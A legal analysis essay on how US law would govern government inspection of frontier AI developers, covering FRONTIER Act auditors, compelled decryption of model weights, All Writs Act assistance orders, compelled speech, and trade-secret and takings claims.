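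The bill calls the licensed auditors independent verification organizations. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license them after approving their testing methods and checking that they were independent of the AI industry. They would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, while the annual audit mainly checks whether the developer does what it promised.

Very large developers would have to give licensed auditors timely access to "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the assessment. The list doesn't expressly include model weights, but an auditor could argue that it needs to run tests on them. The drafters evidently thought audits might involve weights, because the bill's section on state laws mentions requirements to give auditors access to "model weights, training data, source code".

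Developers could protect their secrets by imposing security rules on auditors. For the annual audit, the bill expressly lets developers require review on their premises and restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of materials. For licensed auditors, it requires only that the rules be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A ban on removing weights would probably meet that standard, since the auditor could still test the model on the developer's machines. The auditor would have to report any important limit on its access.

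The government would learn a lot from this process. A licensed auditor would send each assessment to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, without letting the developer edit it first. The under secretary and the attorney general could request the supporting materials, which the auditor would have to keep for at least five years. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or to check earlier findings.

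The text is less consistent about annual audits. One clause gives the under secretary a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The second clause would make the first nearly pointless, so Congress should clarify which it wants.

An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend work on the model or use of it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. The bill doesn't authorize officials to enter a developer's premises or take its weights to investigate the danger, although the secretary might make further testing a condition of lifting an order.

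These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could use this rule to challenge another directive like the one on June 12. The government might answer that it had a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival. Even so, the rule would reduce officials' power to pressure developers to consent to inspections.

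### State laws

The bill would also restrict state audit laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to hire an auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to check their claims.

Under the federal bill, states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, even though the word "new" might seem to protect laws that states have already passed. If courts adopted the summary's interpretation, the federal system would largely determine when a developer had to let an auditor in.

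### Whether a licensed auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment would be easy to avoid if the government could order a private company to conduct its searches. The Supreme Court considered this problem in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test workers' blood and urine after serious accidents. Other rules allowed, but didn't require, railroads to test workers after certain safety violations. The government argued that these optional tests were private searches.

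The Court disagreed. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented the tests, and workers who refused were temporarily barred from safety-related jobs. The government had also shown that it wanted railroads to test workers and share the results. Together, these facts were enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply, even though the railroads could choose not to test.

A developer would argue that its case is stronger, because the FRONTIER Act makes the assessment compulsory. A developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The government would also license the auditor, approve its methods and receive its findings. If an official ordered an extra assessment to answer a particular question, it would be hard to say the auditor was acting on its own initiative.

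*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) also helps the developer. An automatic filter at AOL, an email provider, matched one image attached to Walter Ackerman's email to a known image of child sexual abuse. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit held that this was a government search. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that federal statutes gave the center special powers and required it to work with law enforcement in more than a dozen ways. He added that even if the center was private, it had acted as the government's agent. The analyst had also gone beyond AOL's search by opening material AOL hadn't examined.

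The government would distinguish a licensed auditor from the center. The center could legally receive images that other private organizations couldn't, and it worked closely with police. A developer would choose its auditor from several competing businesses, and the auditor would use its own judgment about what to examine and how often to report.

The government's best comparison is to financial audits. Securities law requires public companies to hire independent accountants, and courts don't ordinarily treat those accountants as government agents. Safety auditors would also examine a company under professional standards, and a ruling that their audits were government searches could raise difficult questions about many other required audits.

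But an accountant mainly produces an opinion for investors, and securities regulators don't normally read the accountant's working papers after every audit. The FRONTIER Act would send the full assessment straight to a government official, who could then ask for the supporting materials. A licensed AI auditor would also be required to search, whereas email providers must report child abuse images they find but have no statutory duty to look for them. Because that search is voluntary, appeals courts have generally treated providers that scan as private parties.

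The developer seems to have the better argument about licensed assessments, especially those the under secretary orders. The annual compliance audit is closer to a financial audit, but the law would still require it and the government would receive the results, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

Winning this argument wouldn't necessarily stop an assessment. In *Skinner*, the Court still upheld the tests without warrants or individual suspicion, because drunk railroad workers could kill people and the rules left little room for arbitrary choices. Regular on-site tests of every very large developer's models would have a good chance of meeting the same standard. The developer could also object in court before paying a penalty, since the attorney general would have to sue to collect it. This is better than S. 2938, but the risk of daily fines building up during the lawsuit might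 still discourage a challenge.

Using assessments to gather evidence for prosecutions would be riskier. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. The Supreme Court refused to apply the exception it had used in *Skinner*, because the program's immediate purpose was to produce evidence for law enforcement. The FRONTIER Act lets auditors refer violations to the attorney general, though most of its penalties are civil. Occasional referrals probably wouldn't turn a safety assessment into a criminal search, but prosecutors who told an auditor what to look for should get a warrant.

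The supporting materials could also expose users' conversations. An auditor checking whether people had used a model to plan cyberattacks might collect thousands of chats, and the bill would let officials request them without a judge's approval. If the auditor acted for the government, users could argue under *Chatrie* that collecting their chats was already a search. If it acted privately, officials who opened chats the auditor had not read would face the same objection as the agents who watched the films in *Walter*.

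## Compelled decryption and technical assistance

Inspectors who lawfully obtain an encrypted file of model weights can't test the model without the key or help from someone who can get around the encryption. The Fifth Amendment limits orders that force people to reveal what they know, and the All Writs Act of 1789 determines when a federal court can order a company to help with a search. Suspects with locked phones have won important Fifth Amendment cases, but an AI company can use almost none of them, though it has better arguments against an order to build something new.

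### The act of production

A person can invoke the privilege against self-incrimination only if the government compels a communication that is both incriminating and testimonial. According to the Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?*, a communication is testimonial if it asserts a fact or discloses information, even by implication. Giving a blood sample or standing in a lineup isn't testimonial. A communication can be incriminating even if it supplies only one link in a chain of evidence, but the person must have a realistic fear of prosecution. An engineer who had signed a false safety report could therefore invoke the privilege in a routine safety inspection, but one who had done nothing wrong couldn't.

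In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these conditions to documents. Taxpayers under investigation had given their accountants' working papers to their lawyers, and the Internal Revenue Service ordered the lawyers to produce them. The Court held that the privilege didn't cover the contents of the papers, because nobody had forced the accountants to write them. But it recognized that producing a document can itself be testimony, because a person who hands over papers admits that they exist, that he has them, and that he believes they are the ones the government described.

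The taxpayers still lost because the government already knew that the papers existed and where they were. The Court called these facts a "foregone conclusion", and admitting them would have added "little or nothing" to the government's information.

In *United States v. Hubbell* (2000), the government knew far less. A prosecutor sent Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, a subpoena for eleven broad categories of documents. Hubbell refused, received immunity and then handed over 13,120 pages, which the prosecutor used to charge him with other crimes. The Supreme Court ruled for Hubbell because the prosecutor hadn't known what papers existed and Hubbell had used his own knowledge to find and sort them. The Court compared this to revealing the combination to a wall safe, rather than surrendering the key to a strongbox.

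Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Scalia, wrote separately that the founders may have understood a "witness" to include anyone who furnishes evidence. That reading would protect people from having to hand over incriminating papers, but the Court hasn't adopted it.

### Passcodes

Courts have generally found that revealing a passcode is testimonial because it discloses the contents of a person's mind. NACDL's *Compelled Decryption Primer* (2025), a guide for defense lawyers, explains that courts disagree about when the foregone conclusion exception applies. Some require the government to already know that the suspect can unlock the device, while others require it to know what files the device contains.

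New Jersey's highest court took the first approach in *State v. Andrews* (2020), which involved a former sheriff's officer accused of warning a drug suspect about an investigation. Prosecutors wanted the passcodes to his two iPhones. The court ordered him to reveal them because the state had already shown that the passcodes existed and that he knew them.

In *Seo v. State* (2020), the Indiana Supreme Court refused to make Katelin Seo unlock her iPhone in a harassment case. It reasoned that unlocking the phone would confirm that she knew the passcode, that the phone contained files and that she possessed them. The state could show only that she knew the passcode. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court had gone further in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019), in which a suspect refused to reveal a 64-character computer password. It held that the foregone conclusion exception, which lets the government compel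 an act that reveals only what it already knows, can never apply to a password.

Supporters of New Jersey's approach argue that a person who enters a passcode communicates only that she knows it. But almost everyone knows the passcode to their own phone, so the exception would nearly always apply. The federal appeals court in Atlanta set a higher standard in 2012, when a suspect refused to decrypt his laptop drives and five external drives. It requires the government to show with "reasonable particularity" that the files exist, where they are, and that they are authentic, as NACDL explains. The U.S. Supreme Court hasn't resolved the disagreement. It declined to review a Utah ruling that protected spoken passcodes, as iDrop News' *Can Police Make You Unlock Your iPhone?* notes.

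These differences could decide a case against someone who stole a model. Suppose state police find an encrypted drive in a former engineer's apartment. To make her unlock it in New Jersey, they would have to show that she knows the password. In Indiana, they would also have to show that the weights are on the drive, perhaps with the developer's records of the download. In Pennsylvania, she could refuse even if the police had a video of her copying the weights.

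### Fingerprints

In *United States v. Payne* (2024), California police stopped Jeremy Payne, a parolee, and used his thumb to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit held that this wasn't testimonial because it "required no cognitive exertion" (quoted in Reason), and compared it to a blood draw. According to the Missouri Sheriffs' Association's *Using detainee's fingerprint to unlock phone not a Fifth Amendment violation* (2024), the court added that the officer could have done the same if Payne had been unconscious.

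The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result in *United States v. Brown* in January 2025. An FBI agent searching the home of Peter Schwartz, a suspect in the January 6 Capitol attack, tried several phone passwords that Schwartz gave him. None worked, so the agent had Schwartz unlock the phone with his thumb. Troutman Pepper Locke's *US v. Brown* (2025) explains that the court compared this to a lie detector test, in which a physical response can reveal what someone knows. By unlocking the phone, Schwartz had shown that he controlled it and knew which finger would open it. The court excluded the incriminating messages on the phone and the evidence the FBI obtained because of them.

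The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Payne* because officers there had grabbed the suspect's thumb, while Schwartz had responded to an agent's request. Troutman Pepper Locke notes that it is still unclear when the privilege covers unlocking a device with a fingerprint. Oddly, the distinction would let officers avoid the privilege by using more force.

The Ninth Circuit's rule has its own oddity. *Opening Pandora's Phone* (Ormsbee, 2025) points out that a passcode as simple as 1-1-1-1 commonly gets constitutional protection, while a fingerprint that unlocks the same phone doesn't.

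### *Minteh v. France*

In *Minteh v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights accepted punishment for suspects who refuse to reveal a passcode. French police stopped Lamin Minteh in 2017 for driving without a seatbelt and found a block of cannabis resin, a phone and €6,680 in cash with traces of drugs on it. They later took three more phones from his home, and he refused to give them his passcodes. French law punishes refusal to disclose a decryption key with up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000 if police suspect that someone used the encrypted device for a serious offense. Courts convicted Minteh of the refusal as well as drug crimes, although investigators had given up trying to open the phones.

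The judges unanimously declared his complaint inadmissible in May 2026. They accepted that police had put pressure on him by threatening a new charge. But the privilege against self-incrimination in European law doesn't cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a blood sample, and the judges decided that the relevant material was the data on the phones, not the passcodes. The police already had the phones, and the judges thought the police could have accessed the data with forensic tools. The judges also pointed to safeguards in French law, including the involvement of a judicial authority and the need to prove that the suspect knew the key.

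Javier Escobar Veas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026) that the court confused what the police ultimately wanted with what they demanded. The passcode existed only in Minteh's mind, and his knowledge of it would have helped prove that he controlled the phones. Escobar Veas also objects that suspects would lose protection as police tools improved, and that nobody had shown that the police could open these phones.

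Fair Trials, which intervened in the case, points out in *The Right to Silence in the Age of Smartphones* that if a suspect claims to have forgotten a passcode, it is unclear who would have to prove what.

The criticism about forensic tools matters especially for model weights. Police can sometimes open a phone by guessing a short passcode, but nobody can guess a randomly generated 256-bit key. The court's reasoning therefore covers a well-encrypted model if it requires only that the data already exist, but doesn't clearly cover one if it depends on police having another way in.

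### Why a company can't use the privilege

American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. Under the collective entity rule, employees can't refuse to produce company records even if the records incriminate them. The Supreme Court denied the privilege to corporations in 1906 and later extended the rule to labor unions and a three-person law partnership.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) shows how strict the rule is. Randy Braswell ran two companies whose other directors, his wife and mother, had no authority over the business. A grand jury subpoenaed the companies' records from him. He argued that after *Fisher*, the question was whether handing over the records would incriminate him, regardless of who owned them. The Court disagreed, five to four, because he held the records as the companies' agent and would be producing them on the companies'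 behalf. If he had never incorporated his business, he would have had the chance to show that producing the records would incriminate him.

Braswell did get one protection, which is that prosecutors can't tell a jury he personally handed over the records. They can still show that the company produced them, and a jury can infer from his position that he knew what was in them. Justice Kennedy argued in dissent that Braswell was still a person being forced to incriminate himself, whatever role the law assigned him.

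The rule also covers modern forms of company. The Justice Department's *Twelve Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2019), a brief in a tax investigation, describes a trial court's order applying it to limited liability companies. An AI developer therefore can't withhold its weights, training data or encryption keys by claiming that they would incriminate it. The act-of-production doctrine could still protect someone who trained a dangerous model alone and never set up a company.

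Under the rule, employees can still refuse to answer some questions. In *Curcio v. United States* (1957), a union official said he didn't have the union's books and refused to say where they were. The Supreme Court held that he had to produce any union records he held, but could refuse to testify about where the others were if his answers might incriminate him.

### A key split among three officers

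Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and splits the key among three officers so that any two of them can reconstruct it. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each officer gets one other point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the officers hold the heights 10, 13 and 16 at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. A single officer learns nothing about the key, because a line from any starting height could pass through that officer's point. Real systems do similar arithmetic with much larger numbers.

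The head of security keeps her share of the decryption key on a company-owned token in an office safe. The chief executive's share is on a company laptop that he unlocks with his fingerprint. The chief scientist has memorized hers. Prosecutors suspect all three of lying to the government about what the model can do, and a grand jury subpoenas the weights in usable form.

The company has to comply, and a judge can fine it until it does. The officers' positions differ.

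The head of security has to hand over the token, which is company property that she holds for the company. Under *Braswell*, prosecutors couldn't tell the jury at her trial that she produced it. They could show that the company produced it, and the jury could infer from her job that she knew about it. With a search warrant, they could take the token from the safe without requiring her to do anything.

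The chief executive probably has to unlock the laptop. In California, under *Payne*, officers with a warrant could use his finger to unlock it. In Washington, D.C., he could cite *Brown*, but that case concerned a personal phone. Prosecutors would answer that the collective entity rule applies because he would be retrieving a company record from a company device. Under that rule, they couldn't use his unlocking of the laptop as evidence that he controlled it, but they could use the company files on it against him.

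The chief scientist has the best argument for refusing. A number she has memorized isn't much like a company record, and *Curcio* protects an employee from having to disclose what she knows. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania accepted a similar argument in 2015 in *SEC v. Huang*, which NACDL lists among the rulings that treat passcodes as testimonial. The Securities and Exchange Commission wanted two former bank analysts to reveal the passcodes to bank-owned phones. The judge held that the passcodes weren't corporate records, since the analysts had chosen them and the bank had kept no copy.

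Prosecutors could overcome the chief scientist's refusal by giving her immunity, but it would have to be broad. In the Atlanta case about encrypted drives, the government promised not to use the suspect's act of decrypting them, but reserved the right to use what it found. The appeals court found this inadequate, according to the Federalist Society article. With proper immunity, prosecutors couldn't use the chief scientist's share, or any evidence they obtained because of it, against her. They could still use the decrypted weights against the company and the other two officers.

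They may not need her, because two shares are enough. If the company had required all three, her refusal could have blocked access, at least until she received immunity. A judge could still fine the company, and would probably be unsympathetic if it had chosen the arrangement to frustrate inspectors.

A developer running a model for customers has to decrypt the weights on its own servers. Engineers who operate those servers can often make a usable copy without any of the three officers, so inspectors would do better to ask for that copy than for the key.

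### Orders to help with a search

A developer with no right to withhold its files may still object to doing new work for the government. The All Writs Act allows federal courts to issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and consistent with established law. Prosecutors have used it to get companies to help carry out warrants.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). FBI agents investigating illegal gambling had a court order to record the numbers dialed from certain phones. They needed spare telephone lines to do it without being noticed, and the company refused to provide them. The Supreme Court upheld the order to help. Later courts have taken three main factors from its reasoning:

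- **Connection to the case.** The company wasn't too far removed from the investigation, because suspects were using its lines to commit crimes.
- **Burden.** The work was easy, the government would pay for it, and the company regularly used the same kind of recording device itself.
- **Necessity.** The agents had no other practical way to carry out the surveillance.

The Court also found that the order was consistent with what Congress had intended in its laws on wiretapping.

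Apple contested the limits of this power in 2016. After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but couldn't unlock it. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable this feature and let the FBI try passcodes by computer. The government stressed that the order covered one phone, that the county, which owned the phone, had consented to the search, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

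Apple asked the judge to cancel the order. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers up to four weeks, and argued that other prosecutors would soon demand the same software. It also said that Congress had never given courts this power, and that making Apple write code would violate its freedom of speech. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the request, so the judge never ruled on these arguments.

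Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to help drug investigators extract data from an older iPhone. Apple could do this without writing new software and had done it for the government dozens of times before. Orenstein reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government such a power over companies like Apple and hadn't done so, and that a court shouldn't use a general statute to grant it instead. He also thought that Apple had too little connection to the crime, that the burden was unreasonable and that the government hadn't proved it needed the help. Prosecutors appealed, but withdrew the appeal when someone gave them the passcode. The decision doesn't bind other judges.

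The department in the hypothetical order couldn't use the All Writs Act on its own authority. It would first have to go to court, for example by applying for an administrative warrant or suing to enforce its order. The result would depend on what the department wanted the developer to do.

An order to decrypt the weights on the developer's own machine should be easy to defend. The developer is the subject of the inspection, so it has a much closer connection to the case than Apple did in San Bernardino, and the work might take an engineer an hour. An order to connect inspectors to an existing version of the model that lacks safeguards should be easy to defend for the same reasons. An order to build a new testing system, or to retrain the model, would look more like the San Bernardino order. Compensation would reduce the burden, but a developer might reasonably say that it can't spare specialists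 for months.

NACDL advises defense lawyers to argue that an order to decrypt isn't necessary if the government has another way in. A developer could similarly object to doing work that government evaluators could do themselves with the access they already have.

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by writing the duty to help into a statute, as it did in 1994 when it required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could carry out wiretaps. That law didn't require the companies to decrypt customers' messages unless they had supplied the encryption and had the information needed to undo it. S. 2938 requires developers to provide "materials and information" but doesn't mention engineering work. A judge who agreed with Orenstein might refuse to add that duty.

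### Cloud providers that can't read their customers' work

The company that owns the chips may be unable to help inspectors see what a developer is doing. Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or moving between machines, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to use it. Confidential computing also protects the data during use. The chip processes it in an isolated area that the data center's operator can't read. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can check a signed report from the chip showing which software is running there.

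*Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines whether the government could make cloud providers monitor AI training despite these protections. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing. Lu's main example is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 under a Biden executive order that President Trump later revoked. The rule would have required providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that might help with cyberattacks, but the proposal didn't explain how a provider would know what a model could do.

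Lu distinguishes between the encrypted work and a provider's own records of computing use, which the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect. A customer that rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, half the threshold in S. 2938. An inspector could therefore use the rental records to rule out a covered training run on those chips without reading any of the customer's data. But a customer could split a larger run among several providers.

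The records can't show what a model was trained to do. The provider would have to read the customer's data to find that out, and Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create such an expectation, because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language. Lu answers that courts have since paid more attention to how people use technology, and that outsiders can't work out an encryption key the way they can translate a language. Her position looks stronger since *Chatrie*, although that case concerned personal records.

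She also thinks a monitoring law could turn providers into government agents if it made them search customers' work. The law on email providers only makes them report what they already know. Cloud providers don't appear to do such searches for their own purposes.

A simpler objection to making the provider break its own protections is that the developer in the hypothetical order has the key. Under *New York Telephone*, the government would struggle to show that it needed the provider's help if it had not first tried to get the weights from the developer. The provider's help would matter more if the developer were abroad and beyond the reach of American courts, or if inspectors had to keep their investigation secret.

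Lu recommends technical methods that avoid the conflict, such as chips that report how much computing they have done and where, without revealing the customer's data. Congress could require these features in new chips, but adding them to an existing system designed to keep its operator out would be much harder.

### Whether compelled code is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it, and how strong that limit is depends on the kind of statement. Under a test from a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising, the government can generally require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks reports of chip use would meet this standard. A requirement to report whether a customer's model might help criminals would be harder to defend, because the provider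 would have to give an opinion on something it can't check.

Lu makes a stronger claim about orders to write code that defeats encryption. In the 1990s, professors challenged export rules that restricted them from publishing encryption programs. Appeals courts agreed that source code, the human-readable form of a program, can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, although the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, the best-known of these cases. Lu argues that a cloud provider's encryption expresses its views on privacy, and that an order to build a way around it would force the provider to contradict its promises to customers. Courts would then apply their strictest test, which she expects a general requirement to fail because it would expose many innocent customers while determined criminals could add their own encryption.

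The argument about expression seems weaker than the one about breadth. Companies advertise many product features that reflect their values, but the government can still order a carmaker to change its brakes. Lu acknowledges that courts distinguish between expressive and functional code, and that scholars disagree about where encryption belongs. She also contrasts a general requirement with a narrow order about one phone. An order to decrypt one developer's model would be closer to the latter.

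Mark and Scher draw a similar distinction between an AI system's algorithms and its weights. They think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, since engineers write them in readable languages and discuss them with one another. They treat the weights differently because nobody discusses a trillion parameters one by one, and the weights are used to run a machine rather than to inform a person. They compare the weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to which the *Bernstein* court did not extend protection. They concede that the law is unsettled and that a company's commercial code might get less protection than a professor's.

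Their analysis is mainly about laws that would stop developers from releasing models. The distinction between algorithms and weights matters less when inspectors demand a file that already exists. Courts routinely order people to hand over letters and emails, which are clearly speech, because producing an existing document doesn't require anyone to express a new message. A developer would therefore have a weak free speech objection to giving inspectors its training code, and a weaker one to giving them its weights.

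The compelled-speech objection is strongest when an order requires new writing. Suppose the department ordered a developer to retrain its model without safeguards, and its engineers had to write hundreds of examples of the model helping with an attack. The developer could plausibly object that its engineers were being forced to write text they found abhorrent. The department could avoid the problem by testing a version of the model from before safety training, or by having its own staff write the examples and run the retraining on the developer's machines.

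## Trade secrets and the taking of property

A developer that must give inspectors its weights can still object to what the government does with them. Trade secret law restricts who may use valuable business information, and the takings clause may require the government to pay if it destroys that information's value as a secret. Neither is likely to stop an inspection, but both affect the terms on which a department can keep, use and share what it learns.

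### What makes a model a trade secret

Federal law defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out. Weights on a guarded server easily meet this definition. A frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a rival with a copy of the weights could offer the same model without that expense. Secrecy is especially important for weights because copyright may not cover numbers produced by a training process. Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download aren't a trade secret.

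Trade secrets can also include training methods, such as the order in which a developer presents its data or the settings that keep a large training run stable. Even failed experiments are valuable, because a rival who knew about them could avoid repeating them. Inspectors could remember these things and take them to their next job, even if they never copied a file.

Training data are a harder case, since much of the text comes from public websites. The secret is usually which sources the developer chose and how it cleaned and combined them. xAI asked a federal judge to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that a model trained on sources its rivals lack can respond in ways that their models can't.

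The judge refused in March 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win. This didn't decide whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). One weakness in its case is that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty. Sokhansanj expects that xAI would have to show why its summary would reveal more than theirs (*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). The department in the hypothetical order wouldn't face this problem of proof, because reviewing a whole training set would plainly reveal the developer's sources.

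### Why secrecy rarely blocks a demand

Trade secret law mainly protects companies from people who steal information or break a promise to keep it confidential. It doesn't give companies an absolute right to withhold that information. In a civil lawsuit, a judge can order a company to reveal a secret and then restrict who sees it. The 2016 federal statute that lets companies sue over stolen secrets exempts lawful government activity. The Supreme Court also held in *Dow Chemical* that trade secret law doesn't define the reach of the Fourth Amendment.

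A trade secret can keep its legal protection when it is shared with someone who must keep it confidential. Developers share their secrets with engineers and cloud companies under confidentiality agreements. If a department has a similar duty of confidentiality, an inspection leaves the developer's legal rights against everyone else intact. Those rights end if the department publishes the weights.

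The industry's complaints about inspections are often about this duty. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the draft bill that led to the FRONTIER Act because its audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That risk is a good reason for the security rules that the FRONTIER Act lets developers impose on auditors, but a weaker reason to have no audits.

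### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when the government has to pay for using a company's trade secrets. Monsanto, whose scientist Haitao Xiang was later caught at O'Hare airport, made pesticides. To sell them, it had to register them and submit safety research, which had cost it more than $23.6 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could use the research when it considered competitors' applications and could release much of it to the public.

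The Court held that the takings clause protects trade secrets if state law treats them as property. It noted that an owner can sell a secret or put it in a trust, much like other property. The most important part of owning a secret is the right to exclude others. If the EPA disclosed Monsanto's data, the company would lose that right even though it could still use the data. A department that gave a developer's weights to a rival therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the developer still had the original file.

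The Court listed three factors for deciding whether there had been a taking: the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interfered with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested. The Court found the last factor strong enough to decide the case by itself. What Monsanto could count on depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data.

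| Date of submission | What the pesticide law promised | Would disclosure, or use for competitors, be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use of them for competitors without consent | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto didn't receive adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, but broad disclosure of safety data | No, if the law at the time of submission allowed it |

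For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, a general law that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose business secrets without authority. The Court said this law doesn't guarantee confidentiality, because Congress might later authorize disclosure. Justice O'Connor disagreed because she thought the threat of punishment gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the promise Congress made in 1972.

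Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted its latest data, and it chose to do so in return for registration. The Court said that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Monsanto also failed to stop the EPA from using any of the data. The Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes, but not to pay in advance. A court generally won't block a taking that Congress has authorized as long as the company can sue the United States for compensation afterwards.

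### *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

Tobacco companies did better in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients in order of amount. The state could publish a list if doing so "could reduce risks to public health" and if its attorney general advised that this wouldn't be an unconstitutional taking. The companies guarded their recipes so closely that only a few employees knew a full one, and suppliers shipped ingredients in packages that disguised the contents.

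Judge Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, distinguished the case from *Monsanto* because the tobacco companies had sued before handing anything over. State law had long protected trade secrets, so the companies could reasonably expect theirs to stay secret. Publication would destroy the secrets completely, and some of the brands were worth billions of dollars. To publish them, the state had to show only that doing so "could" improve public health.

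Torruella pointed to two less damaging laws that the companies obeyed. Texas required similar lists but didn't publish trade secrets. Minnesota made companies' reports public but required them to cover only certain harmful substances.

Massachusetts argued that the companies could keep their secrets by not selling tobacco there. Torruella replied that permission to sell a legal product isn't a valuable government benefit. The pesticide companies had received more, including a period when competitors couldn't use their data.

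This is a less secure precedent than *Monsanto*. The three judges each took a different position (Holland & Knight 2004). Judge Torruella and the dissenting judge agreed on the three-factor test but not on the result. Judge Selya agreed with Torruella's result but would have stopped after finding that the companies reasonably expected secrecy. The court could block the law only because Massachusetts hadn't argued that compensation was the proper remedy, a mistake federal lawyers would probably avoid.

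The Ninth Circuit was less protective in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). It rejected a general challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report price information and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it.

### Weights as a condition of release

S. 2938 would bar a developer from releasing its model unless it gave the department the weights on request. If the department kept the weights confidential and used them only for safety tests, the developer probably couldn't show a taking. This would resemble the Texas tobacco law, because competitors wouldn't see the weights and they would keep their value as a trade secret.

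The developer's claim would be much stronger if the department shared the weights with a rival or ran the model for its own work instead of paying for access. The claim's success could depend on what the government had promised. S. 2938 contains no promise of confidentiality, so a developer that complied without objecting would be in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. The developer should get written terms or sue, as the tobacco companies did, before handing anything over.

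The two sides would also disagree about whether permission to release a model is a valuable benefit. The developer would cite *Philip Morris* and add that S. 2938 gives it no exclusive rights. The department would say that a model able to help make weapons is more like a pesticide than an ordinary product. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a program that made raisin growers give the government part of their crop. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". The department seems to have the better argument for models with a real potential for serious harm, as long as it uses the weights to measure that harm.

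A developer that never releases its model has a better claim, because S. 2938 would still fine it at least $1 million a day for refusing to provide the weights, and it would get nothing in return for them. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the government couldn't demand free copies of a small publisher's books under threat of fines, since the publisher received no real benefit for them. But the publisher would have had to give up printed books, whereas a developer keeps its original file. Courts haven't settled whether copying a secret can count as a physical taking, and Torruella left the question open.

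A takings claim could also depend on when the developer trained its model. Sokhansanj notes that AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, including some released before the law existed, which could strengthen the claim. A federal statute would be safer from takings claims if it covered only models whose training began after it passed. If Congress promised that the government would delete each copy within 30 days and later withdrew that promise, it could set new terms for future models but might have to pay to keep the copies the government already had.

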